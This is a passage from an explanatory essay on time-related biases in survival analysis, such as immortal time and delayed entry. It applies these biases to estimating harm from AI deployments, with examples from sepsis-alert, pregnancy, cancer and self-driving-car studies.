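Starting the trial at month 3 doesn't give an owner planning at launch the risk over the whole year, and it works badly if tools are granted at different times during the first three months. In either case, the trial has to start at launch and compare two plans, "grant the tool at month 3 if there has been no harm" and "never grant it". On launch day nobody can tell which plan a deployment is following, and using its later history to assign it to one would bring back the immortal time.

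The *clone-censor-weight* method avoids this problem by making two copies of each deployment's record and assigning one to each plan, so the two arms are identical at launch. A deployment that causes harm in week five has followed both plans up to then, so its harm event counts in both arms. In the example, each arm has 259 harm events by month 3.

At month 3 the plans diverge. In the "grant" arm, the analyst stops following the copies of deployments that did not get the tool. In the "never" arm, the analyst stops following the copies of those that did. This is called *artificial censoring*, because the deployments are still running and observed. Each arm keeps 370 copies out of 741.

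To make up for the removed copies, each remaining copy gets a *weight* equal to one divided by the probability that a deployment with its history would have stayed on the plan. That probability is one half here, so each copy counts twice, and each arm ends with 259 + 2 × 220 ≈ 699 harm events per 1,000 deployments. If the tool doubles the hazard, the "grant" arm ends with 259 + 2 × 309 ≈ 878, and the owner learns that the tool raises the risk of harm within a year from 70 to 88 percent.

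The weights matter more when owners are more likely to give the tool to reliable agents. In the version with two kinds of deployment, a reliable one in the "grant" arm had an 80 percent chance of staying on the plan and gets a weight of 1.25, while an error-prone one had a 20 percent chance and gets a weight of 5. In the "never" arm the weights are reversed. Weighting restores the mix of deployments that existed just before the decision, and the one-year risk is then 64 percent in both arms. Without weights, it would be 57 percent in the "grant" arm and 73 percent in the "never" arm.

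*Reflections on modern methods* (Maringe, Benitez Majano and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to patients aged 70 to 89 with early-stage lung cancer, comparing surgery within six months of diagnosis with no surgery. A naive analysis put one-year survival 22 percentage points higher with surgery. Cloning and censoring without weights reduced the difference to 17 points, and weighting reduced it to 11, so about half of the correction came from accounting for which patients surgeons chose. Because the copies duplicate some deaths, the usual formulas understate the uncertainty. Maringe and colleagues instead recommend bootstrapping, which repeats the whole procedure on many random resamples of the patients.

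When access can change at any time, the analyst needs to model who gets the tool in each week or month, given the record so far. Murphy-Hill and colleagues fitted roughly this kind of model for a different purpose, estimating each engineer's chance of first using Copilot CLI in a given week from past activity and coworkers' use.

### What the weights assume

The weighted estimate is correct only if the records include everything that affected both the owner's decision and the risk of harm. If an owner withheld the tool after a worrying phone call that was never logged, the weights cannot account for it. The model of who gets access also has to be correct.

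A third condition, *positivity*, is that agents with any given history have some chance of following either plan. Positivity does not hold if the owner never gives the tool to agents with a security warning, because the data include no agents with both a warning and the tool. The analyst must then limit the question to agents without warnings. If only one in a hundred agents with a warning gets the tool, positivity holds, but that agent has a weight of 100, and the result may depend on whether it happens to fail.

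Tankpinou Zoumenou and colleagues found that dividing records into time intervals can make the weights wrong even if the records are complete. Suppose the records are monthly, and a new tool can cause harm within days. The standard method calculates each month's weights from the agents that got through that month without harm, which leaves out the ones the tool harmed fastest. Their correction, in effect, calculates the weights from all agents that were free of harm when the month began. It assumes that harm rarely occurs between the start of the month and the day an agent receives the tool.

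Owners also retire agents for reasons unrelated to the comparison. Voinot and colleagues model this natural censoring separately from artificial censoring. If owners tend to retire agents that are starting to misbehave, weights that account only for tool access won't correct the resulting bias.

Launch dates are harder to deal with. If the study ends in December, a deployment launched in October can be followed for only about three months. Newer deployments may also face different risks, perhaps because attackers have improved. Gasparollo and Stensrud (2026), in *Causal inference with staggered entries and effects that change over calendar time*, show that adjusting for launch date to account for this violates the positivity assumption of common methods, since nobody has observed an October deployment at six months. Estimating its later risk requires an assumption about the period after the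 study. Gasparollo and Stensrud propose calculating how much risk would have to change in that period to erase the estimated effect.

### A start date for agents that never get the tool

The day a tool arrives is a natural time zero for the agent that receives it, but agents that never receive a tool have no such day. Counting those agents from launch and the recipients from month 3 produces the ratio of 0.77 in the first table.

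An agent that runs for ten months without harm and without the tool could have entered a trial in any of those months. *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) describes several valid choices of time zero. The analyst can use the first eligible month, a random eligible month, or every eligible month. Using every month is like starting a new small trial each month, and the analyst then adjusts the uncertainty because the same agent appears repeatedly. As a compromise, the analyst can use every month in which some agent received the tool, plus a matched sample of months in which an eligible agent did not.

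An older method gives each agent in the "never" group a waiting time drawn at random from the recipients' waiting times. It starts follow-up when that time ends and discards any agent that caused harm earlier. In the first example every waiting time is three months, so the method discards the 259 agents that caused harm before then and correctly gives 1.00. Wang and colleagues object that these exclusions change the population under study and leave a comparison group that tends to go longer without the event.

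Whether an agent belongs in the "never" group also depends on what happens after the comparison starts. Suppose that at month 6 the owners give the useless tool to half of the 274 deployments that are still harm-free and without it. If an analyst compares the month-3 recipients with the deployments that never get the tool, counting both from month 3, the ratio is 0.74. This comparison leaves out the 137 deployments that got the tool at month 6, all of which were harmless between months 3 and 6. Keeping them in the comparison group until month 6 brings the ratio back to 1.00. On any date, the comparison group should therefore be the agents that have not yet received the tool.

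*Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* compared three start dates for follow-up, using Japanese records of 148,118 people taking statins, 3,366 of whom later added a fibrate, another drug that lowers blood fats. Starting everyone at their first high blood-fat reading gave fibrate users a hazard ratio of 0.83 for heart attack or stroke. Starting fibrate users at their first fibrate prescription, and everyone else still at the reading, gave 1.13. Matching each user to someone who had gone equally long since the reading without a fibrate gave 1.18 (1.03 to 1.36). The last two ratios are close because only about 2 percent of patients ever took a fibrate, so leaving out their waiting time barely changed the comparison group. The 1.18 may still reflect some confounding, since trials in diabetic patients found no significant change in risk.

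This kind of matching needs a list of the agents or people who could have had the tool on a given date. Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that studies based on public code repositories lack such a list, because a developer who leaves no trace of using an agent may still be using one. Microsoft's staff records and usage logs showed every engineer in the study who could have started using Copilot CLI, and the week each user started. With records like these, an analyst could match each week's new users to colleagues who had not yet started, and count incidents for both groups from that week.

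## A hospital sepsis alert judged by how fast staff responded

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and patients who get antibiotics early are more likely to survive. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning program from Johns Hopkins University, scans hospital records and alerts staff when a patient seems to have or be developing sepsis. A clinician evaluates the alert by opening it and recording whether sepsis is likely. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022), TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in two years at five hospitals. Staff evaluated 53 percent of them within an hour and 73 percent within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated.

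A 2022 study in *Nature Medicine*, led by Roy Adams, examined whether patients did better when staff confirmed the alert quickly. TREWS had monitored 590,736 patients, and the analysis covered 6,877 who had sepsis and whose alert came before their first antibiotic. Staff confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of them but not for the other 2,657. After adjustment for severity and other differences, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the confirmed group (95 percent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7 percent.

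Here the unit is a patient, time zero is the alert, and the exposure is confirmation within three hours. The comparison group includes patients for whom staff confirmed the alert later, rejected it or never opened it. Both groups had the alert, so the study compares quick confirmation with slow or absent confirmation. It does not compare hospitals with and without TREWS.

### Three hours of possible immortal time

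The three-hour window creates the same problem as the 90-day window in the Ontario study of inhaled steroids. A patient who died after 40 minutes, before anyone answered the alert, belonged to the unconfirmed group even if a doctor was about to confirm it.

The TREWS study compared the proportions of patients who died, so the earlier formula for death rates does not apply. Immortal time can distort this comparison only by putting early deaths in the unconfirmed group. Early discharges would have the opposite effect, because a patient who went home after an hour would count as an unconfirmed survivor. Neither side in the later dispute over the study reported how many patients died or left within three hours of the alert, but a rough bound is possible.

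The unconfirmed group would need about 88 early deaths, meaning deaths within three hours of the alert, to account for the whole difference, since 3.3 percent of 2,657 is about 88. About 64 would be enough if staff would otherwise have confirmed all of those alerts in time, because each death would then count in the confirmed group instead. The figure of 64 treats the adjusted death rates implied by the study, about 17.6 and 14.3 percent, as raw rates. Treated the same way, those rates give about 1,075 deaths in total, so 6 to 8 percent of all deaths would have to be early ones.

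The study's entry rules make that unlikely. Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022) copied those rules for their own experiment in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*. The rules admitted only patients who met the criteria for sepsis and received their first antibiotic within 24 hours after the alert, so a patient who died before receiving any antibiotic is in neither group. Each of the 64 to 88 patients would therefore have had to receive an antibiotic and then die within three hours of the alert, without anyone confirming it. Immortal time probably explains only a small part of the 3.3 points, and target-trial emulation could remove that part too.

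The entry rules can also bias the comparison, because whether a patient satisfies them depends on what happens after the alert. A doctor who confirms an alert will probably order antibiotics, sometimes for a patient who would have recovered without them. Such patients enter the study mainly through the confirmed group and make quick confirmation look better than it is. But the rules also exclude patients who died untreated while their alert went unanswered. A faster response might have saved some of them, so excluding them makes quick confirmation look worse than it is. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

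### Lower deaths without any alert

Nemati and colleagues had a different objection. A doctor who already suspects sepsis is likely to confirm the alert and start treatment quickly, and would have treated the patient just as fast without TREWS. The patient's better chances then seem to come from the alert. The version of TREWS that Henry and colleagues described makes this more plausible, because it held back each alert until the record showed a sign of organ dysfunction, by which time staff might already have been investigating.

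To show how large such an effect could be, Nemati and colleagues ran a simulation with no real alert, using emergency department records from UC San Diego and from Grady Hospital in Atlanta. For each patient, they simulated flipping a coin repeatedly from the time of arrival and placed an imaginary alert at the first heads. They then assigned patients to groups using lactate, a substance in the blood that doctors often measure when they suspect sepsis. Of the patients who already had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L by the time of the imaginary alert, a random 60 percent went into the "study" group. Everyone else, including patients with no lactate test, went into the "control" group.

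| Hospital and group | Patients | Median hours to antibiotics | Deaths in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC San Diego, study | 658 | 2.2 | 3.3% |
| UC San Diego, control | 2,745 | 4.6 | 6.4% |
| Grady, study | 1,614 | 1.7 | 3.6% |
| Grady, control | 5,942 | 3.3 | 5.1% |

The study groups received antibiotics sooner and died less often than the control groups, even though no clinician had seen an alert. After adjustment for age, other illnesses, lactate level and organ failure, the odds of death were still 2.21 times as high in the control group at UC San Diego and 1.6 times as high at Grady. The difference disappeared only after adjustment for whether a patient had a lactate result at all.

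This experiment has none of the immortal time described above. Patients were grouped by a test result already in the record at the time of the imaginary alert, so nobody had to survive past the alert to join the study group. The gap in deaths comes from confounding, because the patients whom doctors had already tested differed from the others or received different care.

Conversely, if staff answered alerts in random order over three hours, doctors would be equally worried, on average, about the patients they reached early and late. But patients who died before staff answered their alert would still count as unconfirmed. Correcting the timing would solve that problem, but not the bias from doctors responding faster to patients they are already worried about.

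The experiment shows that confounding could produce a gap as large as the one in the TREWS study, but not that it did. Its assignment rule was extreme, because every patient in the study group had a lactate result before the alert. Its patients were also much less likely to die than those in the TREWS study, so confounding may not produce a gap of the same size among TREWS patients.

### The reply

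In *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’*, Adams, Henry and Saria (2022) answered that clinicians would hardly use an alert that went off at random, let alone reliably document suspected sepsis with it. In their view, the experiment only confirmed what was already known, that patients do better when doctors recognize sepsis early. They also rejected arrival at the emergency department as time zero, because staff may not yet have enough information to act.

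They then tested the objection by repeating their analysis with new variables for whether staff had ordered a lactate test, a blood culture or fluids in the 24 hours before the alert and, if so, how long before the alert. They also added the time of day and measures of how busy the unit was.

Staff had ordered a lactate test before the alert for 73.6 percent of the confirmed group and 64.6 percent of the unconfirmed group. This 9-point gap is much smaller than the one in the coin-flip experiment. For blood cultures, which doctors order to look for infection, the figures were 70.1 and 51.4 percent. That 19-point gap suggests that suspicion differed between the groups before the TREWS alert.

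With the new variables included, mortality was 2.73 percentage points lower in the confirmed group (1.06 to 4.52), a relative reduction of 15.2 percent. The added variables therefore account for about a sixth of the original difference. Crowding does not seem to explain the rest. If it had delayed both the response and the treatment, we would expect the confirmed group's alerts to have come at quieter times, but they came at slightly busier times on the study's measures of recent admissions.

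The reanalysis is good evidence that recorded tests and orders don't explain the whole result. It can't rule out confounding by suspicion because, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can measure a doctor's suspicion directly. Two patients may have had the same tests, one because the doctor was convinced the patient had sepsis and the other as a routine precaution.

Unmeasured differences between the two groups could also hide some of the benefit. In the original study, 75 percent of the confirmed group had a lactate level above 2 mmol/L, compared with 61 percent of the unconfirmed group. If the confirmed patients were sicker in ways the adjustment missed, quick confirmation may have helped by more than the estimated 2.73 points.

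Both sides had a commercial interest. Suchi Saria, a co-author of the reply, founded and runs Bayesian Health, the company that sells the alert. Shamim Nemati and Supreeth Shashikumar, two of the critics, co-founded Healcisio, a start-up from UC San Diego.

### Claims and evidence up to 2026

Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, reviewed nine studies of AI systems deployed in hospitals and clinics. They rated the TREWS study at serious risk of bias, the worst rating among the three non-randomized studies, because of confounding. Clinicians probably respond faster when a patient is more obviously ill or infected, or when a shift is better staffed, and these factors also affect survival.

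The review rated the study at low risk of bias for how it classified patients. That seems generous, since a patient's group depended on what staff did in the three hours after time zero. Taj and colleagues themselves note that the exposure was defined after the alert had fired.

Their search of peer-reviewed studies through May 2026 found no randomized trial of TREWS. Some later accounts still make the evidence sound stronger. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the 2022 study a "trial", although nobody assigned patients to a quick or a slow response. In the trade press, 24x7's *FDA Approves AI Early Warning System Hospital Sepsis Detection* reported that the technology had reduced mortality by 18 percent.

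That figure would be too high even if quick confirmation caused the whole 3.3-point difference, because staff confirmed only 61 percent of the alerts in time. At the implied death rates, about 1,214 of the 6,877 patients would have died if staff had confirmed none of the alerts quickly, compared with about 1,075 who did die. Quick confirmation would then have prevented about 11 percent of deaths in this group. The reduction across all sepsis patients would probably be smaller, because the alert missed some patients and came too late for others, who were already on antibiotics.

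In April 2026 the US medical device regulator, the FDA, cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis device for sale. The supporting study tested whether the device detected sepsis, not whether it saved lives. Across 7,732 hospital visits, the device flagged 185 of 233 sepsis cases (79.4 percent) within 24 hours of onset. This fell short of the study's preset standard. Only 11.7 percent of its flags were correct, partly because 3 percent of the visits involved sepsis. The FDA accepted the device based on its overall performance. In September, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare had approved an add-on payment for it.

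MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026) quotes James Leo, a chief medical officer at the hospital group MemorialCare, who reported a 3.6-point reduction in mortality "when providers engage" with the alert. If that figure compares patients whose clinicians engaged with the alert to those whose clinicians didn't, it has the same two weaknesses as the 2022 comparison, and its confounding could be even worse, depending on what MemorialCare adjusted for.

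Comparing everyone treated before an alert was introduced with everyone treated afterwards avoids grouping patients by response. Boussina and colleagues did this in 2024 for COMPOSER, a different sepsis alert used at UC San Diego. Taj and colleagues report that deaths among 6,217 patients fell by 1.9 percentage points (0.3 to 3.5) compared with a forecast based on the earlier period. Patients whose nurses ignored the alert still counted in the later group, so the difference could not come from singling out patients whose nurses responded quickly. Other changes in care over the same period could have caused it, though, and the review rated the study at moderate risk of bias.

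Taj and colleagues note that two randomized trials of other machine-learning sepsis alerts had too few patients to detect a difference in deaths. In one trial, with 598 patients, an alert combined with a message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group also spent more days alive and out of the hospital. In the other trial, with 574 patients in Thailand, the alert raised the share who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 percent.

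Critical Care Reviews describes a trial of another sepsis alert that needed 65,250 patients to detect a reduction in deaths of less than one percentage point. Its design also solves the problem of time zero. On the control wards, the alert ran in the background without appearing on anyone's screen, so the records can show when each control patient would have triggered it. Researchers could test TREWS in the same way, following every patient from the visible or silent alert and including all of them in the comparison, whether or not anyone responded.

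## Pregnancy studies and AI monitoring that begins after deployment

Researchers who study miscarriage rarely observe pregnancies from the start. Women join a study when they learn they are pregnant, when they first visit a clinic or, in some vaccine studies, when they get a dose. A woman who miscarries in week 7 can't join in week 10. Miscarriage is most common in the first 12 weeks, so the pregnancies missing from the data are often the ones that ended early.

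Zauche, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Receipt of mRNA COVID-19 vaccines preconception and during pregnancy*, studied 2,456 American women who received a vaccine shortly before pregnancy or in its first 20 weeks. Between weeks 6 and 19, 165 of them (6.7 percent) miscarried, compared with 11 to 16 percent of recognized pregnancies in high-income countries. This comparison can make the vaccine seem to prevent miscarriage, partly because 846 of the women had their first dose in week 14 or later, when most of the risk of miscarriage had passed. Only two of those 846 miscarried.

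The researchers therefore counted each woman from the week of her first dose, or from week 6 if the dose came earlier. The number under observation rose from 904 in week 6 to 2,052 in week 19. In week 8, 37 of 1,032 women miscarried, a risk of 3.6 percent, whereas dividing by all 2,456 women would give 1.5 percent. Combining the weekly risks gave a total risk of 14.1 percent (95 percent confidence interval 12.1 to 16.1), within the usual range.

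Two studies in poorer regions show gaps of similar size. For *Weekly miscarriage rates in a community-based prospective cohort study* (Dellicour, Aol and colleagues, 2016), fieldworkers in rural Kenya offered pregnancy tests at home about every three months, but still detected pregnancies at 13.3 weeks on average. *Early pregnancy loss in Belagavi, Karnataka, India 2014–2017* (Dhaded, Somannavar and colleagues, 2018) enrolled three-quarters of its participants before week 12.

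| Study | Miscarriages / pregnancies | Simple share | Risk allowing for late entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, weeks 6 to 19 | 165 / 2,456 | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Kenya, up to week 28 | 89 / 1,134 | 7.8% | 18.9% |
| India, weeks 6 to 19 | 3,598 / 30,166 | 11.9% | 24.4% |

The Indian study used a cruder correction than the other two. It split pregnancy into three periods and counted a woman in a period only if she had enrolled before it began. That leaves out 1,158 miscarriages that happened in the same period as enrollment, but it needs no exact entry dates.

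### Joining the risk set late

In the standard correction, a unit joins the risk set at the age when observation begins. The hazard at age t is then

h(t) = events at age t ÷ units that have entered by then and are still free of the event

The six invented pregnancies below show how this works.

| Pregnancy | Enters study | Leaves study | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | week 6 | week 9 | miscarriage |
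| 2 | week 6 | week 20 | still pregnant |
| 3 | week 8 | week 11 | miscarriage |
| 4 | week 10 | week 20 | still pregnant |
| 5 | week 12 | week 20 | still pregnant |
| 6 | week 14 | week 20 | still pregnant |

Two of the six pregnancies end in miscarriage, a simple share of 33 percent. When pregnancy 1 ends in week 9, the risk set contains only pregnancies 1, 2 and 3, so the estimated risk that week is 1/3. In week 11 the risk set contains pregnancies 2, 3 and 4, and the estimated risk is again 1/3. The estimated chance of reaching week 20 is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the estimated risk of miscarriage is 56 percent. Pregnancies 5 and 6 don't affect this estimate, because nobody was observing them when the miscarriages happened.

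Small risk sets can make the estimate unstable. If pregnancies 2 and 3 had entered in week 10, pregnancy 1 would have been alone in the risk set in week 9. The estimated risk that week would have been 100 percent, and the survival curve would have stayed at zero from then on. To guard against this, Li, Acharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative/Dynamic Time-Dependent ROC Analysis for Left-Truncated and Right-Censored Data*, ignore events in very small risk sets. Their threshold is the fourth root of the sample size, which is ten units in a sample of 10,000. Ignoring real events lowers the estimated risk a little, but a stable curve is usually worth it.

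### Ages that nobody observed

The same correction applies when an analyst fits a formula for the hazard by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Let f(t) = h(t)S(t) be the probability density of an event at age t. A unit that enters at age a and has the event at age t contributes

f(t) / S(a) = h(t) × exp(−∫ₐᵗ h(u) du)

and a unit censored at age c contributes S(c)/S(a). The division by S(a) is there because the unit had to reach age a to be in the data at all. *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan* (2026) uses a likelihood of this kind for very old people in Belgium and the Netherlands, some of whom were already past the study's threshold age when observation began.

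The integral starts at a, so the expression excludes the hazard before entry. Pregnancy 4 contributes S(20)/S(10), which contains no information about its first ten weeks. If no unit enters before some age, an analyst can't estimate the hazard below that age from the data. The 56 percent in the example is therefore the risk for pregnancies that have reached week 6. An analyst can extend a fitted formula back to earlier ages, but no observations at those ages support the result.

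An exception arises when units survive the event and someone recorded its date. UK Biobank, a large British health study, recruited people aged 40 to 69. Zucker and Gorfine (2026), in *Efficient Cumulative Incidence Estimation in Biobank Studies*, note that about half of the roughly 17,000 breast cancers recorded among its female participants came before recruitment. The standard risk set excludes these cases, but their method includes them, which nearly halves the width of the confidence bands and allows estimates for ages below 40. The estimates still apply only to people who lived to 40. Similarly, a dated report of a data leak in month 2 is useful evidence about early harm if the AI system is still running when monitoring begins, but systems shut down after an early leak would still be missing.

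### A fleet monitored from month 6

Monitoring of AI systems often begins after launch because the rule or budget for it comes later, as happened at US agencies whose high-impact systems were already running before the April 2026 deadline. Suppose owners launch 1,000 deployments on the same day and shut each one down after its first harm event. Half are error-prone and half are reliable, with constant hazards of 0.50 and 0.02 a month respectively. Monitoring runs from month 6 to month 12.

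| Age | Error-prone, still running | Reliable, still running | All, still running | Hazard per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.26 |
| Month 6 | 25 | 443 | 468 | 0.046 |
| Month 12 | 1 | 393 | 395 | 0.022 |

The average hazard falls because error-prone deployments cause harm and disappear, not because any deployment becomes safer with age. Statisticians call this a frailty effect. About 61 percent of the fleet causes harm within a year of launch, but the monitoring team sees only 74 harm events among 468 deployments, or 16 percent (counts are rounded). The team can then make three separate mistakes.

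Counting time from the first log entry treats month 6 as if it were launch. The team would report that 16 percent of deployments cause harm in their first six months, when the true figure is 53 percent. Comparisons between fleets would also be wrong. An identical second fleet monitored from its first day would have 0.141 harm events per deployment per month in the first six months of logs, compared with 0.029 for the old fleet, so it would look almost five times as dangerous.

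Cancer research faces the same choice of when to start counting time. *Negative-Control Calibration and E-Value Bounding of Cancer-Survivor Mortality Contrasts* studies survivors who entered a health survey a median of eight years after diagnosis. Its main models count time from the survey examination, and a second set counts from diagnosis with delayed entry. According to the paper, adding time since diagnosis as an ordinary variable would not correct for the absence of people who died before the survey.

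Counting time from entry is a mistake only if the question is about age. Latour and colleagues argue that neither counting from entry nor counting by age is best, because the two methods suit different questions. They simulate a trial that some women enter at 16 weeks of pregnancy and others at 20, with 100 of 1,000 miscarrying before they can enter. Without treatment, the risk of delivery before 37 weeks is 60 percent if everyone enters at 16 weeks and 56 percent for those who actually enter. An owner estimating how much harm to expect from the AI deployments now running can reasonably use the second kind of figure.

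Counting the unseen months as time at risk is an error under either clock. The 468 monitored deployments had 74 harm events in about 2,555 months of observation, a rate of 0.029 a month. Adding six unseen months for each deployment, all of them immortal time, raises the total to about 5,365 months and lowers the rate to 0.014. *CBFB mutations predict endocrine therapy benefit in estrogen receptor–positive breast cancer* corrects for immortal time in a database that patients enter when a laboratory sequences their tumor, often after treatment has begun. The researchers start each patient's time at risk on the sequencing date. They also check their results in a subset of patients who have no immortal time. A fleet owner could do the same with deployments monitored since launch.

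Even a correct harm rate for surviving deployments does not apply to new launches. A team that applied the survivors' rate of 0.029 a month would expect 29 percent of new deployments to cause harm within a year, less than half the true 61 percent. Likewise, according to *Placental Abruption and Perinatal Mortality*, results from pregnancy studies that begin at 20 weeks apply only to pregnancies that have survived that long, and researchers introduce bias if they forget this when interpreting them.

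Monitoring a sample of deployments from launch would allow an estimate of the risk of harm in the first six months, which no calculation can recover from the 468 survivors alone. Suppose the owners had picked 100 of the 1,000 deployments at random and monitored them from the first day. About 53 of those would have caused harm by month 6. About 421 survivors from the rest of the fleet would then join the other 47 in the risk set. The estimated chance of a year without harm is 47/100 × 394/468, or about 0.40, close to the true 0.39. The late entrants make the estimate for the second half of the year much more precise.

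### Monitoring installed because something went wrong

This calculation worked because monitoring was unrelated to a deployment's risk. In practice, an owner may install monitoring after a string of complaints, which can reverse the bias. Zauche and colleagues noted a similar possible bias in their vaccine registry, which women joined voluntarily. If women who had miscarried were more likely to join, the estimated miscarriage risk would be too high.

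A different constructed fleet shows how large this bias can be. All 1,000 deployments start out running smoothly, with a hazard of 0.02 a month. Trouble begins at a rate of 0.05 a month and raises the hazard to 0.20, and owners install monitoring as soon as trouble begins. Within a year, 437 deployments (44 percent) cause harm. Owners monitor 406 deployments, and 275 of those cause harm, so a simple count gives a risk of 68 percent among monitored deployments.

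The delayed-entry correction makes this worse. At every age, the risk set contains only deployments already in trouble, so the estimated hazard stays at 0.20 and the estimated one-year risk is 91 percent. The fleet's true hazard rises from 0.02 at launch to 0.06 at month 12.

The correction fails because it uses the monitored deployments to represent all harm-free deployments of the same age. That is reasonable if monitoring begins for reasons unrelated to the risk of harm, but here the risk set excludes smoothly running deployments at every age. An incident database is the extreme case, since a deployment enters it only by causing harm. The Kenyan researchers avoided that problem by excluding 33 pregnancies that they learned of only when the pregnancy ended.

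Cancer databases built on genetic tests of tumors have this weakness, because doctors may order a test when the disease gets worse. Kehl, Schrag and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Temporal Selection Bias in Genomic Testing*, looked for it in 4,777 patients at one institution. They used a version of Kendall's tau, a measure of association that runs from −1 to 1 and is zero if the time from diagnosis to testing is unrelated to survival. Tau was −0.18 (−0.21 to −0.15), so patients tested later tended to die sooner than expected. The association was absent among patients diagnosed at stage IV (0.01) but present at every earlier stage, which suggests that many of the earlier-stage patients were tested after a relapse.

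In *Estimating survival parameters under conditionally independent left truncation*, Sondhi (2022) describes a simpler test, which adds each patient's entry time as a variable in a Cox model with delayed entry. In 1,256 men with metastatic prostate cancer, the hazard of death was 1 percent higher for each extra month between the start of treatment and the genetic test. After adjustment for age, race, year of diagnosis, type of clinic and features of the tumor, the hazard ratio per month was 1.00 (0.99 to 1.01).

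Both tests compare monitored deployments only with one another, so they can miss an error that comes from differences between monitored and unmonitored deployments. In the troubled fleet, every monitored deployment has a hazard of 0.20 regardless of when monitoring began, so neither test would find an association. The tests would be more likely to detect a problem in a fleet where some deployments had routine monitoring from launch and others got it after trouble began, because the late entrants would then be riskier than the early ones.

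### Corrections for entry that depends on risk

If recorded features explain why some units enter late, weighting can correct the estimate. Let G(t | Z) be the probability that a unit with features Z comes under observation before age t. An event seen at age t gets the weight 1/G(t | Z). If owners monitor only 20 percent of customer-service agents by month 2, a harm event seen in such an agent at month 2 counts five times, to represent itself and four events that nobody saw. Weighting can't correct for unseen events in the first fleet before month 6, because nobody monitored it then and G is zero at those ages.

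The weights depend on a correct model of who enters when. *Doubly Robust Estimation under Covariate-Induced Dependent Left Truncation* (Wang, Ying and Xu, 2022) combines such a model with a second model of the time to the event, using a method designed to tolerate an error in one of them. Both models must still use features that account for the whole link between entry and risk.

Sondhi instead reweights the patients in the database to resemble a reference group that did not need a test to be included. This lowered the estimated median survival of the prostate cancer patients from 17.8 to 16.5 months. For AI systems, the reference group could be an inventory that lists every deployment, monitored or not, with its purpose and permissions. But Sondhi's features date from the start of treatment, so they won't explain the timing of the test if doctors order it because a patient has since got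 worse. Sondhi acknowledges this limitation. The same problem arises in the troubled fleet, where all deployments are identical at launch.

Kehl and colleagues suggest copula or transformation models, which assume a formula for the dependence between entry and survival and so don't need to explain why it exists. Sondhi objects that such assumptions can't be tested with observed data. The objection seems right, since two formulas can fit the monitored units equally well but give different results for the units nobody observed.

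In *Proximal Survival Analysis for Dependent Left Truncation* (2025), Wang, Ying and Xu allow for unmeasured causes of late entry if researchers have stand-ins for them. Their example is a study of aging in Honolulu that enrolled only people without cognitive impairment. General health probably affected both when people enrolled and how soon they became impaired or died, but the study had no direct measure of it. The paper uses two kinds of stand-in. Grip strength may be related to entry but is related to the outcome only through health. Education, drinking and smoking may affect the outcome but are related to entry only through hidden factors such as health and social status.

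The method replaces the weight 1/G with a function estimated from these stand-ins. Researchers must correctly sort the measured variables into the two kinds of stand-in and a third group, such as blood pressure, that may be directly related to both entry and the outcome. Variables like education and smoking must vary enough to reflect the hidden factors, and every sort of person must have some chance of entering before the event. Wang, Ying and Xu assume that a suitable function exists. They choose a simple form for it in advance because small errors in the data can produce large errors in the function.

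For AI systems, support tickets might work as the first kind of stand-in, since they can prompt an owner to install monitoring but don't cause harm. The difficulty of an agent's tasks could be the second kind, but only if owners ignore it when deciding what to monitor, which seems doubtful. The method also treats the hidden factor as fixed, so it suits a deployment that was badly built from the start better than one that begins to fail in its fifth month.

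Outside data can replace some of these assumptions. In *Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) imagine a study that begins three years after a group of heart transplants and so misses everyone who died earlier, while an older registry covers all the patients. Their method divides each patient's likelihood by the probability of being in the data, which researchers must be able to calculate. They prove that when the registry supplies the baseline hazard, a standard fitting procedure finds the true effects of patients' characteristics, given enough data. When the baseline must also be estimated from the incomplete data, the procedure can give a wrong answer, and in some cases more than one answer fits the data. A vendor that knows how often harm occurs across all its customers could provide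 such a baseline for a smaller study with detailed logs.

Owners can also extend monitoring to every deployment, which makes entry independent of risk from that date onward. Suppose the owners of the troubled fleet do this at month 6. About 794 deployments are still free of harm, of which 137 are in trouble and already monitored. The analyst should let all 794 enter the risk set at month 6 and set aside the earlier logs. The estimated hazard at that age is then 0.05, which is correct for the fleet. Using only the newly monitored deployments would give 0.02.

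## Self-driving cars and AI incident databases

A fleet owner can monitor every deployment, but outside researchers have to work with public records, most of which list only things that went wrong. The best of these records cover self-driving cars, because governments require companies to report crashes. For most other AI systems, the main public sources are databases built from news stories.

### Crash reports

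California adopted its first rules for testing self-driving cars in May 2014 (Autoblog, 2014). By then, Google had been testing on the state's roads for about five years. Before 2026, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions* required companies to report, within ten days, any collision that caused damage, injury or death, but only if the car was operating under a testing permit. Companies also reported their test mileage every year. These requirements therefore stopped applying to a car once it moved from testing to paid rides. This is right censoring, and it probably biases the data, because companies tend to start selling rides when their cars drive well.

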